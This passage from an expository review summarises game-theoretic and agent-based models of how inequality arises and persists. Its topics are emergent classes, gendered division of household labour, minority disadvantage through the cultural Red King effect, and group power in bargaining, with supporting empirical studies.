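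Weisbuch's disagreement with Axtell and colleagues is partly about the word "emergence". They used it to mean only that a pattern arises from local interactions, but he notes that their title suggests classes arise in a previously egalitarian society. The later work mostly counts against that stronger claim. In the replications, identical agents could create classes by chance only in small groups with short memories or a crude rule of reply. All three teams found that a discriminatory convention between tagged groups can sustain itself once it exists, whether agents learn from their opponents' claims or from their own earnings.

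### Inequality without tags

Agents who learn from their earnings can also become unequal without any tags, if each keeps bargaining with the same few neighbours. Oliveira (2023), in *The emergence of social inequality*, seated 120 agents at a simulated round table, each with two neighbours and the same starting wealth. Each pair of neighbours bargains over a ten-slice pie whose size is their combined wealth. An agent claims between one and ten slices and must make the same claim to both neighbours.

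Oliveira's agents use Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Each agent estimates the payoff from every possible claim and corrects the estimate when the actual payoff is higher or lower. At first it mostly tries claims at random. It does so about 17 percent of the time by round 100 and less than 1 percent by the final round, round 3,000. After the first 1,000 rounds, an agent's wealth becomes its estimate of what its best claim earns, so agents who have done well bring more wealth to later bargains.

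Across 100 runs the agents learned to use about 98 percent of the resources but ended up with unequal wealth. Nearly all finished with between 0.4 and 1.5 times their starting wealth. An agent whose neighbours both claim six slices can do no better than claim four, and as experimentation dies out, accidents of early learning become permanent. Oliveira concludes that a society of absolute equality can't last, but a simulation of one game with one learning rule can't support a claim that strong. This inequality also isn't a discriminatory convention, because the agents can't see any group membership and each responds only to its own two neighbours.

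Oliveira contrasts his finding with that of Axtell and colleagues, whom he reads as linking inequality with waste. That link holds in their fractious states. But in their simplest class system, where greens average 60 and yellows 40, the whole resource is used, and they say that equal and discriminatory norms are equally efficient.

Oliveira also studied societies with up to 12 classes, but he built the classes in from the start by giving agents different wealth and numbers of neighbours. The initial differences disappeared with four classes, but with 12, agents who started richer also ended richer. He then let agents move in each round to the position that matched their current wealth. The average wealth of each of the 12 classes hardly changed, while wealth within each class became more uniform. He takes this to mean that social mobility makes a class system more robust.

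In a last variant, Oliveira represented unequal access to knowledge by making agents in the top three classes choose at random 5 percent of the time and those in the bottom three always choose at random. The top classes gained a little and the bottom classes lost proportionally far more. Oliveira calls this an efficient equilibrium that the poor accept because they have a better chance of moving up. However, agents who always choose at random can't accept or reject anything, since nothing they experience affects what they claim. Two such agents bargaining with each other would also together claim more than the whole pie 55 percent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with his report that almost no resources go to waste.

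## Why would households divide labour by gender?

Running a household is often a complementary coordination game, in which two players do well only if they take different roles. If both partners plough and neither cooks, they will go hungry. In the demand game, by contrast, two people can make the same claim and both do well.

### Two roles and two types

Suppose that each partner in a couple gets a payoff of 1 if one ploughs and the other cooks, and nothing if both choose the same job. If the partners have no way of knowing who should do which job, each can only guess. When both jobs are equally likely to be chosen, half of all couples succeed, and the average payoff is 0.5. Favouring one job lowers the success rate, to 42 percent if 70 percent of people choose to plough. But if every couple contains a man and a woman, all couples succeed when they follow the rule that men plough and women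 cook, or the opposite rule.

The roles may also differ in value. In their review of O'Connor's book, Watkins and Smead use a game in which one role is worth 1 and the other 3.

| | Worse role | Better role |
|---|---|---|
| **Worse role** | 0, 0 | **1, 3** |
| **Better role** | **3, 1** | 0, 0 |

Without types, people move towards the better role until it no longer earns more than the other, which happens when three-quarters of them choose it. Someone in the better role then has a one-in-four chance of earning 3, and someone in the worse role has a three-in-four chance of earning 1, so both average 0.75. Only 37.5 percent of pairs succeed, because so many people choose the better role.

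When a rule assigns roles by type, every pair succeeds. The favoured side gets 3 and the other side gets 1, so even the disadvantaged side gets 0.25 more than the average without types. This holds however large the gap between the roles is, because if the better role is worth *x*, the average without types is *x*/(1 + *x*), which is always below 1.

The disadvantaged side gains from dividing labour because a person in the worse role does better with a partner in the other role than with one who does the same work. In hawk–dove contests, by contrast, a dove does better against another dove than against a hawk, and the losing group ended up worse off than it had been without labels.

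The rule is better than guessing, but that doesn't make it fair. The opposite rule would give the disadvantaged side 3, and partners who took turns would average 2 each. But taking turns requires both partners to learn both jobs. In *Gendered Division of Labor Served a Purpose*, an essay for general readers in Behavioral Scientist, O'Connor gives the example of turning wool into a sweater, which takes expertise that not everyone in a family needs. If girls and boys know in advance which work they will do, they can start learning it early.

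### How could gender become the dividing line?

O'Connor argues in her book that gender exists in order to divide labour. Watkins and Smead modelled how this might happen in a population that is half men and half women, who meet in random pairs and at first ignore sex. The population settles at an average payoff of 0.75. A few people then adopt a rule that assigns roles by sex whenever a man and a woman meet. They still average 0.75 with everyone else but do better with one another, so the rule spreads. By the end, the average payoff is about 1.4. It would be 2 if every pair were mixed, but same-sex pairs gain nothing from the rule.

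The reviewers then asked why a population would settle on two types. They added three equally common eye colours, so random pairs differed in eye colour two-thirds of the time but in sex only half the time. In 1,000 simulations, 61 percent of populations divided the roles by eye colour and 39 percent by gender. When the reviewers also allowed a rule based on height, which can assign roles in every pair, the share using gender fell to 30 percent. They concluded that gender is not an especially good solution to the coordination problem, and that people probably use it because they already notice sex for reproductive reasons. If so, gender did not arise from a population without categories.

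The objection is weaker for households than for strangers. If every couple consists of a man and a woman, gender distinguishes the partners in every couple, while three eye colours would do so in only two-thirds of them. Height would also work in every couple, but children could not learn the right skills in advance because they could not know whether they would be taller than their future partner. However, this reply assumes that households are mixed-sex. Watkins and Smead point out that many species reproduce sexually without forming households, so the need to reproduce does not explain why people live in such pairs.

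O'Connor's models also assume that people copy others of their own gender. The philosopher Daniel Saunders asked how this habit could have started before there was any gendered work to learn. According to O'Connor, Saunders's simulations show that gendered learning and gendered behaviour can develop together.

### From roles to income and leisure

In *Evolving a Gendered Division of Labor*, O'Connor (2025) presents a model in which men copy successful men and women copy successful women. The population always ends up with the two genders in complementary roles, and the same copying passes these roles on to the next generation. In older game-theoretic models, young people instead foresee what a future spouse will need and choose their skills to do well in the marriage market. The typical result is two equilibria, each with work perfectly divided by gender. O'Connor objects that these models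 require young people to make complicated calculations, which every generation has to repeat, and don't explain why a pattern would last.

Once roles are in place, they can affect how a couple divides income or leisure. This division is modelled as a demand game, separate from the game that determines the roles. A partner who earns money or controls the food would have more to live on if the household broke up, and can therefore hold out for a larger share. So even if two roles are equally pleasant, the one that brings in income may lead to an advantage later.

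According to the plough hypothesis, men usually did the ploughing because it takes considerable upper-body strength, and this gave them control over food production. O'Connor cites a 2013 study by Alesina and colleagues, who found that men tend to have more economic advantage and power in societies that traditionally farmed with the plough than in those that used the hoe. This finding fits the hypothesis, but societies that took up the plough may also have differed in other ways that affected women's position.

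A more direct test did not find the expected effect. In *Bargaining between the sexes*, Deb, Saunders and colleagues studied 23 couples among the BaYaka of Congo and 54 among the Agta of the Philippines, two hunter-gatherer peoples with little material wealth. They estimated how much support each person could expect outside the household from how many gifts of honey or rice campmates gave them in an experimental game. They measured leisure by recording what everyone was doing at intervals through the day.

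On average, men had 55 percent of a couple's leisure among the BaYaka and 49 percent among the Agta. Individual couples were less equal than these averages suggest, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points in both groups, but partners with more support from campmates did not clearly get more leisure.

The samples were small, and the BaYaka are expected to share food with anyone who asks, so personal popularity may matter little to someone who leaves a marriage. The result therefore doesn't rule out bargaining over leisure where one partner controls most of the income. But BaYaka men typically hunt and collect honey while women fish and gather, and their leisure is close to equal, so a division of labour need not give one sex more leisure.

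### How arbitrary is the division?

O'Connor (2020), in *Measuring Conventionality*, argues that conventions can be more or less arbitrary. If two assignments of a task work equally well, chance decides between them. If one works better, perhaps because of a physical difference between the sexes, it has a larger basin of attraction, but a population may still reach the other. She measures how uncertain the outcome is with Shannon entropy, a formula from information theory:

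*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *i*. *H* is 1 when two outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. In her household model, *H* falls from 1 to 0.47 when one assignment gives both partners a bonus of 4, and to 0.24 when the bonus is 9. These values imply that the better assignment emerges from about 90 and 96 percent of starting points, respectively.

She also applied the measure to a 1973 survey by Murdock and Provost, who recorded which sex performed 50 tasks in 185 cultures. Only men hunted large aquatic animals, so hunting them scores 0. Spinning, mostly women's work, scores 0.52. Making leather goods scores 0.99, because men did it about as often as women. Rope making, carrying burdens and looking after small animals also varied between societies.

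A task can have a high score even if chance did not decide who did it. Local conditions could favour men in one place and women in another, and neighbouring societies may have copied each other. O'Connor also left out tasks that both sexes performed in a significant number of cultures, so her scores cover only work that societies assigned by gender.

Big-game hunting is nearly always men's work and infant care nearly always women's, but both have exceptions. Deb and colleagues cite a report that 85 percent of women in one Agta group hunted, including women who were pregnant or nursing. They also note that fathers among the Aka, who are related to the BaYaka people they studied, provide more direct childcare than fathers in any other recorded culture.

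### Comparative advantage

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard alternative explanation. He argued that a household gains when each partner specialises in the work at which they have a comparative advantage, meaning the work for which they give up less other work than their partner would. Small biological differences, or differences in how families raise boys and girls, could give women this advantage in housework.

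Comparative advantage can lead the higher earner to do the chores. Suppose that a chore takes a woman one hour and her husband two, and that she earns 30 an hour and he earns 20. The chore costs the household 30 in lost wages if she does it and 40 if he does it, so she should do it. If her wage rises above 40, he should do it instead.

A convention may not respond to wages in this way, because each partner can keep expecting the usual arrangement after it has lost its original advantage. But the two explanations overlap. If a society trains only girls to cook, women will be better at cooking, so the convention itself creates a comparative advantage. O'Connor's model also allows for sex differences in productivity. The dispute is about how much of the division these differences explain, and whether couples change it when the costs change.

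### Do chores follow earnings?

Hancock and colleagues found in an early draft of their study that women adjust both paid work and housework to some extent as their relative earning power changes, as Becker's account predicts. Men's housework, as mentioned earlier, barely changes with relative earning power.

Women who earn more than their male partners still do more of the housework. Economists found the same pattern when they counted only cooking, cleaning and work on the home's interior, and also in couples without children, so childcare can't explain it. In a long-running American survey that tracked couples over the years, the division of housework changed only slightly when the woman became the main earner, so the pattern isn't just a matter of couples needing time to adjust. Partners in that survey did about equal amounts if only the woman had a job, but in a separate American time-use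 survey there was a gap even then.

A lack of skill does not easily explain why married men do less housework than married women. Childless single men do nearly as much housework as childless single women, and the difference is large only among married people. When men in couples stop working for pay, their housework increases a little and their leisure much more.

Siminski and Yetsenga estimated that a woman would have to be 109 times more productive in paid work than her male partner for the couple to share domestic work equally. The estimate shows how weakly the division of chores responded to relative productivity in their data, but it is too far beyond any normal wage gap to be a realistic forecast for a couple. They think the true figure is probably even higher, since people's wages partly reflect how they divided their time in the past.

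These findings suggest that comparative advantage isn't the whole explanation, but they don't show that copying within each gender produced the pattern. Evidence from immigrants bears more directly on cultural learning. Hancock and colleagues found that the ratio of women's to men's unpaid work in immigrants' countries of origin predicted how the immigrants divided unpaid work in the United States. This is consistent with people bringing learned roles with them, though they may also bring different preferences.

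O'Connor suggests that gender roles persist partly because they save couples from negotiating. *Behavioral Scientist* quotes a woman who had divided chores with her husband at random. After they had a child, their negotiations became more contentious and each felt like the one doing everything. One couple's story can't show how common this is, but it suggests that couples who drop gender roles may still need some other way to decide who does what.

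Same-sex couples need some difference other than gender to decide who does which work. O'Connor's household model assumes a man and a woman, which she acknowledges limits the analysis. The evidence on whether same-sex couples use earnings instead is mixed. In the American data that Hancock and colleagues used, the higher earner did less housework in both gay and lesbian couples. Men in male couples also responded to their predicted share of household wages as much as women in mixed couples did. Siminski and Yetsenga, using Australian data, found that being more productive in paid work had a small effect on the division of labour in mixed couples and none in same-sex couples.

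Part of this disagreement may come from how the researchers measured economic advantage. A partner who works fewer hours will usually earn less and have more time for chores, even if both partners have the same hourly wage, so comparing actual earnings can make wages look more important than they are. But this can't explain the result for male couples, which was based on predicted wages.

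## Does belonging to a minority bring a worse bargain by itself?

In a household of one man and one woman, each partner deals with the other gender equally often, but in a workplace one group may be much smaller. O'Connor's Nautilus article *Minority groups lose when they collaborate with power* gives the example of a business or academic discipline in which 10 percent of people are women. If people there meet at random, nine in ten of a woman's encounters are with men, but only one in ten of a man's encounters is with a woman. A woman therefore has nine times as many chances as a man to learn how the other group bargains.

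This ratio doesn't depend on random mixing. Every mixed encounter involves one person from each group, so both groups have the same number of mixed encounters, but the smaller group divides them among fewer people. In an example from the philosopher Justin Bruner, the minority is 20 percent of the population and people become somewhat more likely to meet members of their own group. The share of a minority member's encounters that are with the majority falls from 80 to 64 percent, and the share of a majority member's encounters that are with the minority falls from 20 to 16 percent, so the ratio is still four to one. In Bruner's simulations with this tendency (*Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, 2017), conventions that disadvantage the minority were as likely as under random mixing, but minority members suffered less from them because they met the majority less often.

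### The Red Queen and the Red King

The idea that learning speed affects who gets more comes from biology. According to the Red Queen hypothesis, a species that evolves faster than its predators, prey or parasites has an advantage over them. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, studied mutualisms, in which two species benefit each other. Ants, for example, protect aphids and receive a sugary liquid in return, but each species does better if the other contributes more. Bergstrom and Lachmann found that the slower-evolving species is likely to get the larger share, and they called this the Red King effect. In a book chapter, they explain that slow evolution in effect keeps a species from quickly changing its behavior, which lets it commit to a threat.

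O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, compares the slower-adapting group to a driver in the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Unlike that driver, no group in these models adapts slowly on purpose.

Bergstrom and Lachmann set one species to evolve faster than the other. Bruner noticed that a difference in group size would by itself produce a difference in learning speed, since minority members have more to gain or lose from how they treat the other group. The outcome is called the cultural Red King effect when the slower-learning group, usually the majority, ends up with the larger share, and the cultural Red Queen effect when the faster-learning group does.

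### Who gives way first?

A demand game with only two claims, Low (40) and High (60), is enough to produce both effects. Low always earns 40. High earns 60 unless the opponent also claims High. If a share *h* of the other group claims High, then High is better than Low when

60(1 − *h*) > 40, or *h* < 1/3

Suppose that half of each group starts by claiming High against the other. High earns 30 on average, less than Low, so people in both groups begin switching to Low. If the minority learns nine times as fast under the replicator dynamics, its share claiming High falls to one third when the majority's has only fallen from 50 to about 49 percent. Majority members now earn more from High, so they switch back to it. Minority members still face opponents of whom about half claim High, so they continue towards Low. The majority ends up with 60 and the minority with 40.

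If only a fifth of each group starts out claiming High, High earns 48 on average, and both groups move towards it. The minority is the first to have more than a third of its members claiming High, which makes Low the better claim for the majority, and this time the minority ends up with 60. If one group starts above one third and the other below it, the group that starts above gets the larger share, however fast each group learns.

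To see which effect is more common, we can take the extreme case in which the faster group finishes adapting before the slower group starts. The outcome then depends only on the slower group's starting mix of claims. If more than a third of its members claim High, the faster group settles on Low and the slower group learns to claim High. If every starting share is equally likely, this happens two-thirds of the time.

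If the low claim is a fraction *L* of the resource, High is better while *h* is below (1 − 2*L*)/(1 − *L*). In the extreme case, the slower group gets the larger share with probability *L*/(1 − *L*).

| Low and High | High is better while fewer opponents than this claim High | Slower group's chance of the larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 45 and 55 | 18% | 82% |
| 40 and 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 33⅓ and 66⅔ | 50% | 50% |
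| 30 and 70 | 57% | 43% |
| 20 and 80 | 75% | 25% |

Fast learners tend to become cautious when the choice is between claiming 55 and 45, because claiming 55 risks 45 to gain 10 more. They tend to become bold when the choice is between 80 and 20, because a person who claims 80 risks 20 to gain 60 more. The advantage switches between fast and slow learners when the low claim is one third of the resource, because the possible loss then equals the possible gain.

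*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) describes the same switch in Bergstrom and Lachmann's model. In that model, the two unequal outcomes give 2 to one side and 1 to the other, and two partners who both give way get *k* each. The outcome that favors the slower species has the larger basin of attraction if *k* is above 1, and the outcome that favors the faster species does if *k* is below 1. When *k* is exactly 1, the game is the demand game with claims of one-third and two-thirds. Veller and colleagues count only the games with *k* below 1 as true mutualisms, because both species then prefer either unequal arrangement to any failure to coordinate. So in this model the Red King effect occurs in the games where partners have more conflict.

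The number of individuals who interact at once can also reverse the result. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, modeled two species, one evolving eight times as fast as the other. When individuals interact in pairs, being selfish is the better choice while fewer than a third of the partners are selfish, as with High in the game of 40 and 60, and the slower species usually wins. When 20 individuals interact and a single generous one is enough to produce the benefit, being selfish is better until about 94 percent are selfish, and the faster species then wins from most starting points. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, found that adding rewards to the model can also turn one effect into the other.

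### The cost of conflict

In the hawk–dove game, the severity of an injury has the same role as the size of the low claim. With the earlier values of 4 for the prize and 8 for an injury, fighting is better than yielding when fewer than half of one's opponents are hawks, and this threshold of one half gives neither fast nor slow learners an advantage. Raising the injury value to 16 lowers the threshold to one quarter. When the difference in learning speed is extreme, the slower group then becomes the hawks from three-quarters of starting points, compared with only a fifth if the injury value is 5.

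In *Red Queen and Red King Effects in Cultural Agent-Based Modeling*, Amadae and Watts (2022) simulated a majority and a minority. They found that the majority tends to come out ahead when conflict does a lot of damage, and the minority when it does little. Making conflict more damaging can therefore favour the majority even if an injury harms members of both groups equally.

### When people can also claim half

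In Bruner's main simulations, people can claim 40, 50 or 60, so an equal split is possible. He used replicator dynamics in which the payoff from a claim depends on how often a person meets each group, and started each simulation from a random mix of strategies. When the two groups were the same size, nearly 60 percent of simulations ended in an equal split between them, and the rest favoured each group equally often. When the minority made up 1 percent of the population, about 62 percent of simulations ended with the minority claiming 40 and the majority claiming 60. Fewer than 7 percent ended with the reverse, which leaves about 31 percent for the equal split.

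These frequencies are close to those expected in the extreme case, where the majority hardly moves and the minority settles on the best reply to the majority's starting mix. When all mixes of the three claims are equally likely, that reply is Low for 62 percent of them, Medium for 30 percent and High for 8 percent. This also explains why the effect has a ceiling in Bruner's model, since making the minority smaller has no further effect once it already adapts before the majority has moved.

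Minority members therefore adapt to whatever the majority happened to be doing at the start. In this game, they have reason to claim Low if more than a fifth of the majority claim High, unless Low claims are very common. If nearly everyone in the majority claims Medium from the beginning, the minority learns to claim Medium too, and learning faster does not harm it.

The average loss is smaller than one might expect from the 62 percent. Averaged over all of Bruner's outcomes, members of the 1 percent minority would get about 44 or 45 out of 100 when they bargain with the majority, compared with 50 if the groups were the same size. But nearly all their encounters are with the majority, so this loss affects most of their bargains. Majority members gain on average when they meet the minority, but they meet it too rarely for this to make much difference.

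Bruner also found that the effect disappears under one version of best reply, in which the same fraction of each group updates its behaviour in every period, however often its members have met the other group. Both groups then adapt equally fast, and neither has an advantage. He notes that if the same number of people updated in each group, the minority would again learn faster. The effect thus requires people to learn faster about those they deal with more often, which is plausible when they learn from their own encounters but less so when they follow general advice or a company rule.

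The disadvantage also depends on how accurately people identify each other's group. A minority of 25 percent was at a disadvantage only when people identified their partner's group correctly more than 95 percent of the time. Below that accuracy, the equal split became overwhelmingly likely. Bruner concludes that the effect is especially likely for race and gender, which people can usually identify reliably. It would be less likely for groups whose members are hard to recognise.

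In another game, faster learning helped the minority. Two people want to meet, but one prefers a coffeehouse and the other a teahouse. Neither choice is safe, because both get nothing if they go to different places. If meeting at their preferred place is worth 2 and meeting at the other is worth 1, minority members do better going to their favourite as long as more than a third of the majority go there too. Two-thirds of the possible starting mixes of majority choices meet this condition. In Bruner's simulations with a 5 percent minority, the two groups settled on the minority's preferred place more than 64 percent of the time.

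### Agents who learn from their own encounters

O'Connor tested whether the effect depends on Bruner's equations by varying the group sizes in Axtell and colleagues' simulation. Agents in this simulation choose their claims based on what they remember instead of copying others. In her version, they start with empty memories and choose their first claims at random. Because a memory changes only when an agent meets someone, minority agents update their picture of the majority more often than majority agents update theirs of the minority. She used populations of 10, 20 or 100 agents, with majorities of up to 90 percent, and in her main runs the agents made no random errors.

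When the low claim was 30, 40 or 45, the larger the majority, the more likely it was to end up claiming High. When the low claim was 10 or 20, the minority had the advantage, but this effect was weaker. The average payoffs against an even mix of the three claims may explain this pattern.

| Low, Medium, High | Low earns | Medium earns | High earns | O'Connor's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 60 | 40 | 33 | 20 | Majority advantage |
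| 30, 50, 70 | 30 | 33 | 23 | Majority advantage |
| 20, 50, 80 | 20 | 33 | 27 | Weaker minority advantage |

When the low claim is 40, fast learners do best to switch to Low at once. When it is 30, Medium is slightly better than Low, and High is clearly the worst. When it is 20, Medium is best, followed by High, so most populations settle on the equal split and few minorities get the chance to claim High. Adding Medium also changes the low claim at which the advantage switches between faster and slower learners. A low claim of 30 favours the faster learners when there are only two claims, but the slower ones when there are three.

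The majority can be more likely to come out ahead than in Bruner's model. With claims of 45, 50 and 55, O'Connor found settings in which the majority was almost certain to end up claiming High. That convention gives a minority member 45 out of 100, only 5 less than an equal split, so the most likely disadvantage is also one of the smallest. Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, simulated six majority and two minority agents who could claim only 40 or 60, and the majority came out ahead in 65 percent of runs. When they had people play the same game for money, minority members also earned less on average.

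### What makes the disadvantage worse?

O'Connor first added risk aversion, meaning that each extra unit of the resource matters less to a person than the one before. She assumed that a person who receives *x* tenths of the resource values it at 3 ln(*x* + 1). Against an even mix of claims of 20 (Low), 50 (Medium) and 80 (High), Low is worth 3.3 on average, Medium 3.6 and High 2.2. Risk aversion therefore makes Low better than High, reversing their earlier order, and in the simulations it turned the minority's advantage into a disadvantage. When agents could claim any multiple of 10 from 10 to 90, it likewise shifted a small advantage from the minority to the majority.

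O'Connor calls her formula somewhat arbitrary but expects other risk-averse preferences to have a similar effect. She cites survey research by Guiso and Paiella, who found that people with more assets are less risk-averse. A poor minority would therefore tend to suffer more from the effect than a rich one, even though both learn equally fast.

She then added in-group preference. When an agent first meets a member of the other group, it claims High with some probability and otherwise picks a claim at random. After that, it makes the best reply to its memories, as before. With claims of 30, 50 and 70 and a 90 percent majority, the share of runs in which the majority ended up claiming High rose from 20 percent to about 85 percent as this probability increased. With claims of 20, 50 and 80, the minority's advantage turned into a disadvantage. Both groups are equally hostile in this version, but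 minority members meet the other group's hostility sooner and more often, so they learn to claim less.

Existing unfair norms had a similar effect. O'Connor had in mind workplaces such as law firms, which women entered as a small minority after nearly all lawyers had long been men. With some probability, majority agents claim High and minority agents claim Low when they first meet the other group, as they might if they had learned these roles elsewhere. The more often agents did this, the more likely the majority was to get the larger share. Minority members adapt quickly to this initial unfair treatment, whereas slower learners might not have adapted before the majority changed.

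O'Connor argues that adding risk aversion, in-group preference and unfair norms makes the cultural Red King effect more plausible in real populations, where all three are common. But these additions also weaken the claim that minority status is enough by itself. In the standard game, where players demand 30, 50 or 70, a 90 percent majority got the larger share in only a fifth of runs when first claims were neutral. It did so in 85 percent of runs only when initial hostility was high. Group size therefore helps decide which side loses, but much of the inequality comes from how aggressively people treat strangers from the other group. O'Connor did not estimate that hostility from data, so we can't use her percentages to judge how large the effect is in an actual workplace.

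### Other reasons for learning slowly

One group might adapt more slowly than another for reasons other than size. O'Connor points to an earlier result by Young, in which members of two groups bargain based on samples of past bargains. If one group sees a shorter record, a short run of unusual claims can change its members' minds more easily. Young proved that this group gets the smaller share under the convention that lasts longest when errors are rare. Edoardo Gallo found the same for groups whose members have fewer contacts to learn about recent claims from. In his laboratory experiment, groups with fewer connections also did worse on average.

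A majority could gain this advantage through clubs, better education or written records that the other group can't use. But a minority whose members share their experience might be harder to sway than its size suggests. It could then hold out longer against unfair claims, though it would also be slower to notice when the majority began to give way.

A difference in speed may matter less over very long periods. Veller and colleagues studied finite populations and found that a shorter generation time affected which arrangement two species reached first. When mutations were rare, however, it didn't affect how much time they spent in each arrangement in the long run. But in O'Connor's model, when agents made random errors 10 percent of the time, the majority still spent more time claiming High if the low claim was 45, and less if it was 20.

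## What do outside options and power add?

Groups can also differ in how much their members lose when a bargain fails. An employer with many applicants, for example, loses little if one turns down the job. Most models of power in this field give the powerful player a better disagreement point, or outside option.

A player can also gain power by making failure to agree worse for the other side. In 1953 Nash reinterpreted the disagreement point as the result of threats. Whoever can make the more credible threat lowers the opponent's fallback and gets a better deal.

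### How a fallback changes a claim

In the game with claims of 40 and 60, suppose that a player gets a fallback of *d*, instead of nothing, when both sides claim High. If a share *h* of the other group claims High, High is then better than Low when

60(1 − *h*) + *dh* > 40, or *h* < 20/(60 − *d*)

| Player's fallback | High is better while fewer opponents than this claim High |
|---|---|
| −20 (the opponent can punish) | 25% |
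| 0 | 33% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 67% |
| 40 | 100% |

Suppose that greens get 20 when bargaining fails and yellows get nothing, and that 40 percent of each group initially claims High against the other. Greens earn more by claiming High and yellows earn more by claiming Low, so the population moves to the convention that favours greens. If greens also got nothing when bargaining failed, both groups would start moving towards Low.

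A better fallback makes the larger share more likely but does not guarantee it. If both groups learn equally fast under the replicator dynamics and every starting mix is equally likely, about 63 percent of starting points lead to greens getting 60, compared with 50 percent when the fallbacks are equal. In the remaining cases greens get 40, and they accept it because a green who refuses gets only 20.

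In Nash's theory of rational bargaining, by contrast, the player with the better fallback always gets more, as long as the possible divisions allow it. His solution is the division that maximises (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), where *u* is what each player gets and *d* is each player's fallback. With 100 to divide and fallbacks of 20 and 0, each player gets their fallback plus half of the remaining 80, which gives 60 and 40. Young proved that a population learning from samples of past claims favours the same division in the long run, when errors are rare. LaCroix and O'Connor (2021) note in *Power by Association* that the reason is different. Rational bargainers take the fallbacks into account when they choose, whereas in Young's model the fallbacks affect which claims become common.

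Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, modelled power in academic hierarchies as a higher baseline of success, less to lose if a collaboration fails, or greater rewards for working alone. They found that the less powerful side can end up at a disadvantage in each case. When every member of one group has a better fallback, the convention in which that group claims High becomes more likely.

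A higher baseline adds the same amount to every payoff, so it can't change which claim is best. But it can slow learning in the discrete-time replicator dynamics. If half of a group claims Low and earns 40 while the other half claims High and earns 30, the share claiming Low rises to 57 percent after one step. With a baseline of 100 added to both payoffs, the share rises only to 52 percent. A group with a high baseline may therefore gain from slow learning even when it is as large as the other group.

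People in experiments respond to power, but less than theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, had people earn their fallbacks before bargaining. About a quarter of the time, one person's fallback was worth more than half the resource, so an equal split would have left them worse off than no deal. People still underused their advantage. *An Experimental Analysis of Asymmetric Power in Conflict Bargaining* measured power as the chance of winning a conflict if bargaining failed. More powerful people demanded more, but the differences were smaller than predicted. The percentages from simple models may therefore overstate how much a better fallback helps.

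### Power by association

Wives who earn more than their husbands often still do more of the housework, which their individual outside options can't explain. LaCroix and O'Connor suggest that people bargain under conventions that depend on their group's power, and that a few powerful members can shift these conventions for everyone.

The simulations use the memory-based model of Axtell and colleagues with two equal groups and no random errors, with 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. In the simplest version, everyone has a fallback of zero except a few members of one group. As the fallback of these few rises, their whole group becomes more likely to claim High and less likely to claim Low. One powerful person in a population of ten is enough to produce this effect. One person has less influence in a larger population, but four powerful people out of 40 have a stronger effect than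 one out of ten.

LaCroix and O'Connor illustrate this with two players who can each claim 40 (Low), 50 (Medium) or 60 (High). The first player remembers her partner claiming Medium once and High three times, and the second remembers four Low claims. If the first player has no fallback, she expects 40 from Low and an average of 12.5 from Medium, so she claims Low and the pattern is fixed. With a fallback of 40, she expects an average of 42.5 from Medium, so she claims that instead. If her partner then keeps claiming High, all three claims earn her 40 and she picks at random. A few random High claims can lead her partner to claim Low, and her best claim is then High.

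In a larger population, the people who meet this player assume that members of her group behave alike, so they also become more cautious with the other members, who benefit as a result. The powerful player never has to threaten anyone, because her fallback lets her make claims that would be too risky for others.

The effect also appears when the favoured group is stronger only on average. In another version, fallbacks varied within both groups, averaging 30 in one and 20 in the other. The group with the higher average was still more likely to get the larger share. When it did, some members of the disadvantaged group got less than the people they bargained with, despite having better fallbacks.

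LaCroix and O'Connor cite Viola Desmond, a prominent member of the Black community in Nova Scotia. In 1946 a theatre had her violently removed from its unofficial whites-only section, and a court convicted her of not paying theatre tax. Her case shows that personal standing may not protect someone from a rule about their group. But it is weaker evidence for the model, in which people follow the convention without being forced to.

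People don't treat everyone in a group alike once they know them, so LaCroix and O'Connor let agents remember each partner separately and rely on experience with the partner's group only until they had enough memories of that partner. In populations of 40, the ordinary members of the favoured group did almost as well as the powerful ones, unless the powerful members' fallbacks were so high that those members would never claim Low.

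The group effect disappeared only when agents had permanent partners from the start, because they learned nothing from anyone else. When powerful members had a fallback of 45 and agents mixed for 100 rounds before settling into pairs, 90 percent of the powerful members ended up claiming High. So did 31 percent of the ordinary members, about twice as many as without a power difference. This version is closest to household bargaining, and its results suggest that even brief experience with other people can influence a lasting relationship.

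Equal numbers of powerful people don't ensure equal treatment either. LaCroix and O'Connor gave each group four powerful members but let one group's powerful members influence the other group's memories twice as often, and the group with more influence gained an advantage. They compare this to American media that often show white people as rich and Black people as poor.

### When past winnings improve the next bargain

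A convention that gives one group more can make that group richer, which may improve its fallback in later bargains. LaCroix and O'Connor expect such a cycle, but they keep each agent's fallback fixed during a simulation. *Avoiding the bullies (2021)*, which studies contests where dominant individuals are sure to win any conflict, criticises earlier models for treating the bully's advantage as fixed. It also lets individuals choose their partners, so weaker ones may have an alternative to accepting bad terms.

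The formula above shows how growing wealth could protect a convention. Greens who claim High with no fallback do better to switch to Low once more than a third of yellows claim High against them. If their savings give them a fallback of 30, greens can keep claiming High until more than two-thirds of yellows do the same. Their share of each bargain is still 60, but twice as many yellows would have to claim High to change the convention.

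In Jeong's (2013) *Bargaining and Wealth Accumulation*, savings have this kind of effect. Randomly matched people bargain over output, which they can consume or store. Consuming nothing causes extra suffering, so a person with nothing stored loses more if bargaining fails. This gives a rich person a stronger bargaining position than a poor person, even if the two are otherwise identical.

Klein, Marx and Scheller (2020), in *Rationality in context*, found another way for inequality to grow. In their simulation, two partners stay together for a fixed number of rounds, between 10 and 20. Neither earns anything until at least one of them gives way by making a modest demand. From then on, the one who gave way earns 1 per round and the other earns 3, or both earn 2 if they gave way together. An agent's toughness is the number of rounds it will wait before giving way. If two agents with toughness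 3 and 6 are together for ten rounds, they earn nothing in the first three, and over the other seven the first earns 7 and the second earns 21.

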